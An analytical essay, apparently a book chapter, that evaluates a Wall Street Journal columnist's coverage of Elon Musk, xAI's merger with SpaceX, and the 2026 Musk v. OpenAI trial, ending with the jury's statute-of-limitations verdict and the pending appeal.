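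Higgins mostly put the plan into plain words. In a passage from his piece in Slashdot's *More Tech Moguls Want to Build Data Centers in Outer Space* (2025), he explains that the moon base would make satellites and "throw them into orbit with a catapult". He also recalls that Musk had earlier said he was four to five years away from the 100 gigawatts. Higgins did find a scientist who believed in orbital computing, Phil Metzger of the University of Central Florida. The catapult line is funny, and readers of *Power Play* will recognize the tone, but it is not an argument that the plan would fail. Such an argument would need to include the cost of launching the hardware, cooling it in a vacuum and replacing it when it broke.

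Musk was more definite at Davos in January 2026. "The lowest-cost place to put AI will be in space," he said, and he expected this within two or three years, according to Fortune (2026). Given how his Model 3 forecasts turned out, the date deserves less confidence than the general idea, which Google and Bezos are also pursuing.

### The merger with SpaceX

Orbital data centers were also Musk's reason for combining xAI with SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, entirely in stock. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company's shares.

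Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) gave a financial explanation for the deal. xAI, which by then also owned X, had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. The deal looks like Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, in which a healthier Musk company also took over a weaker one. The two explanations are compatible, since xAI needed money and would also need rockets to put computers in orbit.

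Meanwhile, people were leaving xAI. Jimmy Ba, whose research had been critical to Grok, resigned in February amid reported tension over demands for better models, and Tony Wu left the same week. On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). By then only two of his co-founders remained, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen. Electrek (2026) pointed out that Musk had just sold his own investors the company he was now calling broken.

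xAI blamed OpenAI for some of its losses. In September 2025 it sued, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its engineers to get at trade secrets behind Grok. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026, a month after the jury rejected Musk's own suit.

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing also revealed that xAI was renting out to a rival the computing facilities it had built to power Grok. The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* quotes Musk's response: "I will never give up. Never." Leasing out spare computers can make sense for a company that is short of revenue, but one that expects to overtake its rivals would normally need most of its computers itself.

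By the summer Musk was fairly open about being behind. In July he said that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's and admitted, "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, citing a report in The Information with five anonymous sources). xAI is now called SpaceXAI, and Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, that it would become SpaceXSI because President Trump had ordered that AI be called "super intelligence".

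### Whether Musk means his warnings

Musk worried about AI long before he had an AI product to sell. At his birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013, he argued with Larry Page that AI without safeguards might replace humans or make them extinct, according to Walter Isaacson in TIME's *THE CONTROL KEY* (2023). This was two years before OpenAI was founded and ten before xAI. In 2023, Altman texted Musk privately to say that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologized but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune. His fear seems sincere, since he has expressed it for so long and to people he was not trying to sell anything.

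The case that Musk had a competitive motive is based mostly on what he did after 2023. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked why Musk had signed the letter calling for a pause without disclosing xAI. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed, which does not explain why he didn't disclose xAI. The Verge says he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but Quartz's date puts the incorporation 13 days before the letter came out. A six-month halt on models beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI but not xAI, which did not have a model yet. Still, many of the other signatories were academics with no company to protect, so the letter was not just a trick to help Musk catch up.

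Savitt also asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source, given Musk's complaints about OpenAI's secrecy. "No, but it will," Musk said. xAI's corporate status was also awkward for him. He had set the company up as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while his first lawsuit was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. When his own lawyer asked whether xAI competed with OpenAI, Musk testified that it was "technically competitive but much smaller", The Wall Street Journal reported.

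OpenAI's "chief futurist" testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The outburst is clearer evidence of a bad temper than of indifference to safety. Some of the rivalry is personal. Ars Technica noted that many people saw the lawsuit as a grudge match (*Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future*, 2026), and two months after the verdict the two men were accusing each other of scamming investors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*).

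Musk probably believes both that AI is dangerous and that the remedy is for him to be in charge. That would explain why he demanded control of OpenAI in 2017 and of Tesla's AI in 2024, and why he keeps warning about a race he is spending tens of billions of dollars to win. He still says his company needs to build powerful AI before others do, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, couldn't understand the reason he gave in August 2026.

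Musk has partly admitted the problem with this position. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). If starting one more lab to balance Google had that effect, starting xAI to balance OpenAI very likely did too. At the launch of Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had come to terms with the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. That remark is compatible with sincere concern about the risk, but it gives little reason to trust him to manage it.

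In September 2026 Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic all pushed for slower development of the most advanced AI. Musk's self-interest is not a sufficient reason to dismiss the warning in this case. A slowdown would suit xAI because it is behind, but his rivals supported one even though they had more to lose.

### Higgins on AI risk

Higgins is not known to have taken a position on how dangerous AI is, or on whether Musk's warnings are sincere. On "Bold Names", he asks other people for their views. He and his co-host, Christopher Mims, asked Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, what AI could really do and what was "fantasy", according to The Wall Street Journal's *WSJ’s The Future of Everything podcast*. He interviewed Brandon Tseng, whose company Shield AI builds autonomous drones, about the future of war. The show also devoted an episode to the Microsoft AI chief's idea of "humanist superintelligence",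 according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Microsoft’s AI Chief Defines ‘Humanist Super Intelligence’*.

These guests all run businesses that sell AI. They know the technology well, but they have reasons to describe its risks as ones their own companies can manage, as Musk does with xAI.

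## The lawsuit and OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

Higgins's only known piece about the lawsuit is a column from early May 2026, written after Musk had spent three days on the witness stand. By then the case was more than two years old, and Musk had switched courts, changed his legal theory and revised his plans for any money he won. Angel Au-Yeung and other colleagues wrote the Journal's news reports on the trial.

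### From a contract to a charity

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of breaking its founding agreement by putting profit first. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that OpenAI also suspected the suit was a ruse to get hold of its technology. The suspicion had some basis, since a plaintiff can demand internal documents and Musk already owned a competitor. But the documents that later made news were old emails and Brockman's journal, which would be no use in building a chatbot.

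Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court, with new lawyers and new legal theories (Local News Matters, *Before the bell rings*, 2026). The case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, who had tried the dispute between Epic Games and Apple that opens Higgins's *iWar*.

Musk's new theory, that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity, did not depend on the missing contract. Its weakness was that the law mostly leaves the policing of charities to state attorneys general, not donors. Brian Quinn, a law professor at Boston College, told Fortune (2024) that donors who sue to recover or redirect their money always lose: "Once the money is handed over, that's it." Fortune also noted that one of Musk's demands, about GPT-4, would have benefited xAI.

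In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop OpenAI from restructuring until the case was over. To get one, a plaintiff normally must show that he is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm no later judgment could repair. Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyers at a hearing in February 2025 that their claim of irreparable harm was a stretch. She refused the injunction in March but offered an early trial on the legality of the conversion, so she evidently did not think the question was frivolous.

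That spring, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity". But California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, and OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. On 1 May the judge dismissed Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but allowed his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed.

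### What OpenAI changed

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a company that capped investors' returns, at up to 100 times their money for the earliest investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, after Microsoft and most of the staff supported him.

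The OpenAI plan that Musk first tried to stop would have ended this arrangement by turning the company's business into a public benefit corporation, independent of the nonprofit's board. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) explained that such a company has no limit on what its investors can earn. Investors had made tens of billions of dollars conditional on such a change. A funding round led by the Japanese company SoftBank required OpenAI to finish by the end of 2025, and an earlier round had allowed two years.

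On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the part of its plan that would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control. Fortune (2025) called this an about-face after more than a year of work, and listed regulators, AI safety advocates and competitors among the objectors. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the same day that the suit would continue. He had a reason to go on, because OpenAI still intended to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' profits.

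OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. Lawyers, bankers and two state attorneys general had spent 18 months negotiating the change, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. California and Delaware had a say because OpenAI's charity operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware. Both states agreed not to oppose the new structure in return for conditions.

The business is now OpenAI Group PBC. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of it and Microsoft 27%, while employees and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, and on questions of safety and security the directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' returns.

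OpenAI therefore says that the nonprofit is still in charge, and formally it is. Critics reply that nearly the same people sit on both boards, which makes the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors much weaker, since its board members would have to dismiss themselves. They also object that the nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps, which would have been an enormous sum if AGI proved as valuable as OpenAI hoped. It now has an ordinary minority stake, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

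The objection about money seems sounder than the one about control. Altman's quick return in 2023 had already shown how little the old board could do once investors and staff opposed it, so the nonprofit may not have lost much practical power under the new structure. It did lose its claim to the largest profits. Whether that was a bad trade depends on how likely those profits were and whether investors would have kept funding the research with the caps in place.

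By then, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, saying it was looking for ties to Musk. "It sure looks like it's an attempt to intimidate folks," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which was subpoenaed, told TIME.

The agreements were a serious setback for Musk. The officials normally responsible under the law for protecting charities had examined the structure and accepted it, and Musk, a former donor, was now asking a court to undo it. But they had not ruled on whether anyone had wronged the charity earlier, and that part of his case survived. In January 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft lost their last attempt to avoid a trial, as *Musk-Altman rift widens as judge approves cage match* (2026) reported.

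### The claims and the money

Two claims reached the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). To prove breach of charitable trust, Musk had to show, roughly, that he had given money for a particular charitable purpose and that the people running OpenAI had used the charity's assets for something else. OpenAI answered that he had donated without conditions. To prove unjust enrichment, he had to show that the defendants had gained something they could not fairly keep. He also had to have sued within the legal time limit.

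The sums were very large because Musk asked for disgorgement, which is based on what the defendant gained, not what the plaintiff lost. In January 2026 he put the figure at up to $134 billion, about 3,500 times what he had donated. OpenAI objected that his calculation reduced the contribution of ChatGPT's inventors to "zero", according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI* (2026). During the trial, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* gave the figure as $134 billion, OPB as $150 billion, and The Wall Street Journal as more than $180 billion.

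On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands and asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI a nonprofit research organization again, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). In a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026), OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" meant to inject "chaos into the proceedings".

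The change made Musk's position more coherent, since he said that others had robbed a charity and now wanted the money to go back to it. The transfer was also odd, because the Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group and would have borne about a quarter of whatever the company paid through a fall in the value of its own shares. Microsoft, the staff and the other investors would have borne the rest.

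By giving up the money, Musk answered the suspicion that he was suing to enrich himself, but not the suspicion that he was suing to hurt a competitor. Removing OpenAI's two leaders and taking apart the company just before it went public would have helped xAI no matter who received the damages.

### Three weeks in Oakland

The trial opened on 28 April 2026. Before the jury came in, Gonzalez Rogers scolded Musk and Altman for bickering on social media, where Musk had been writing about "Scam Altman" and "Greg Stockman". She also ruled that whether AI might destroy humanity was outside the trial's scope, although Musk kept returning to the subject.

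Savitt raised the deadline in his opening statement for OpenAI, telling the jurors that Musk had known what OpenAI was doing years earlier than he claimed, according to The Ringer (2026). Musk answered that he had at first thought OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was compatible with the charity's mission. "I don’t think I had a basis for filing a lawsuit before I did," he said, in testimony reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that the company's investments broke any commitment.

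Musk also admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The admission was embarrassing because he was accusing OpenAI of taking what wasn't its own, though it had no bearing on the charity. On the last day of testimony, when Musk's lawyer called something about Savitt's case ironic, the judge replied that the entire trial was "a giant irony".

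### Higgins's column

Higgins focused more on Altman than on the lawsuit. *The lore of Sam Altman is being tested like never before* (2026) opens with the investor Paul Graham's old remark that you could drop Altman on an island full of cannibals and find him king five years later. "Now, the cannibals are at the gate," Higgins writes. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and losing customers to its rival Anthropic, and someone had attacked Altman's home. On the day of the opening arguments, Altman had to appear by recorded video at an Amazon event in San Francisco, explaining that his schedule had been "taken away" from him.

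Higgins asks whether Altman will turn out like Musk, who survived his company's worst years, or like Travis Kalanick, who built Uber and lost his job before it went public. He draws on his Tesla history, *Power Play*. Some of Tesla's directors doubted in 2008 that Musk should be chief executive, and Higgins thinks the company could easily have ended up as a supplier of battery packs. Musk "muscled through", and people now tell the story as though that was inevitable.

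The comparison is good, and Higgins was unusually well placed to make it. It is also a reason to be careful about judging Altman in the middle of a crisis, because Musk would have looked like a poor bet in 2008 too. But Higgins is kinder to Musk when he weighs what the two men have achieved. He credits Musk with the way a Tesla Model Y drives and with reviving people's hopes for space, then says that Altman's record of changing the world is "less obvious". It is hard to call Altman's effect less obvious than a car that drives well, because ChatGPT had by then changed how a very large number of people work and study, for better or worse.

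Higgins quotes a juror who described Musk in a questionnaire as a "world-class jerk", and says Musk sometimes came across as thin-skinned on the stand.

Higgins gives the law only a few sentences. He summarises OpenAI's defence and says that some legal scholars doubted Musk would win. He makes no forecast of his own and doesn't mention the deadline, which would soon decide the case. He thinks Musk had "already won in a lot of ways", having spent two years persuading people that Altman was a swindler. On the first day of the trial, Axios' *Musk vs. Altman is about what we don't already know* (2026) had similarly argued that the damaging information that might come out was what mattered, almost regardless of the verdict, and that Altman had more to lose.

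Higgins sees the belief that Altman can't be trusted as the lasting danger to OpenAI. To show how widely people hold that belief, he cites a man he overheard in a bar near Altman's home telling the bartender that Altman was "actually Satan". But the man was worried about AI and jobs, not about Altman's honesty. Higgins could have used stronger evidence from his own newspaper, which reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged lies, many backed by screenshots, before the board fired him.

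Higgins also cites a report by his colleague Berber Jin that OpenAI had missed its own revenue targets, along with the finance chief's reply that the company was beating its plan. The Journal then discloses News Corp's content-licensing deal with OpenAI. The deal dates from May 2024 and was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, so Higgins's employer had a financial interest in OpenAI's health. Nothing in the column suggests that this softened his treatment of OpenAI, and if anything he was harder on OpenAI than on Musk.

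### The verdict

The nine jurors began deliberating on 18 May and found unanimously, about two hours later, that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were two to three years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Counted back from the federal suit, those limits put the cut-off dates in August 2021 and August 2022.

Such a limit normally runs from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, of the wrong. The case therefore depended on what Musk knew and when, as a Washington Post reporter explained on PBS. OpenAI had sent him the announcement of its for-profit arm in March 2019. In September 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to an OpenAI model, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Both dates fall before the earlier cut-off, which weakened his case. His best reply was that the real betrayal came later, with Microsoft's much larger investment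 in 2023, but the jury did not accept this argument.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026), so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The trial therefore didn't vindicate Altman, and Musk can't claim that the jury believed him. The scholars whom Higgins mentioned were right about the result, though not necessarily about the reason. Quinn had expected the case to fail because donors have no right to their money back, but the court never had to settle that question.

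The jury was only advisory because Musk was asking for remedies that American law leaves to judges, so Gonzalez Rogers could have disregarded its verdict. She had said beforehand that she would very likely follow it, according to ABC7 News. She accepted the verdict at once and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, as quoted in Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. Her decision also ended the claims against Microsoft. She had planned a second phase, without the jury, to decide damages and the future of Altman and Brockman, but it was no longer needed.

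Musk complained that the two men had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote. He meant this as an attack on the verdict, but it fairly describes what the jury had to decide. Deadlines for filing lawsuits exist because memories fade and because other people build on arrangements that nobody has challenged. Both reasons apply here. Witnesses were recalling conversations from 2017, and investors had since put tens of billions of dollars into the company.

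Higgins's remark that Musk had already won looks weaker after the verdict. Musk obtained none of the remedies he sought. Altman kept his job, the restructuring stood, and OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, remained on track to go public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The newspaper's view that neither side was unscathed is more accurate. The trial hurt Altman's reputation, but it also drew public attention to Musk's own demands for control of OpenAI.

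### The appeal and the Texas case

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the decision created "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). A ruling about one donor's delay would not permit anyone to loot a charity, since an attorney general could still sue. No decision on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026. Musk would probably need to find a legal mistake, such as a wrong instruction to the jury about when the time limit for suing began, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what a person knew.

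Musk's companies also sued OpenAI and Apple in Texas in 2025, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and a jury in Fort Worth will hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). This suit concerns competition and not the charity, so the May verdict does not decide it. OpenAI's lead lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who led Epic Games' case against Apple.
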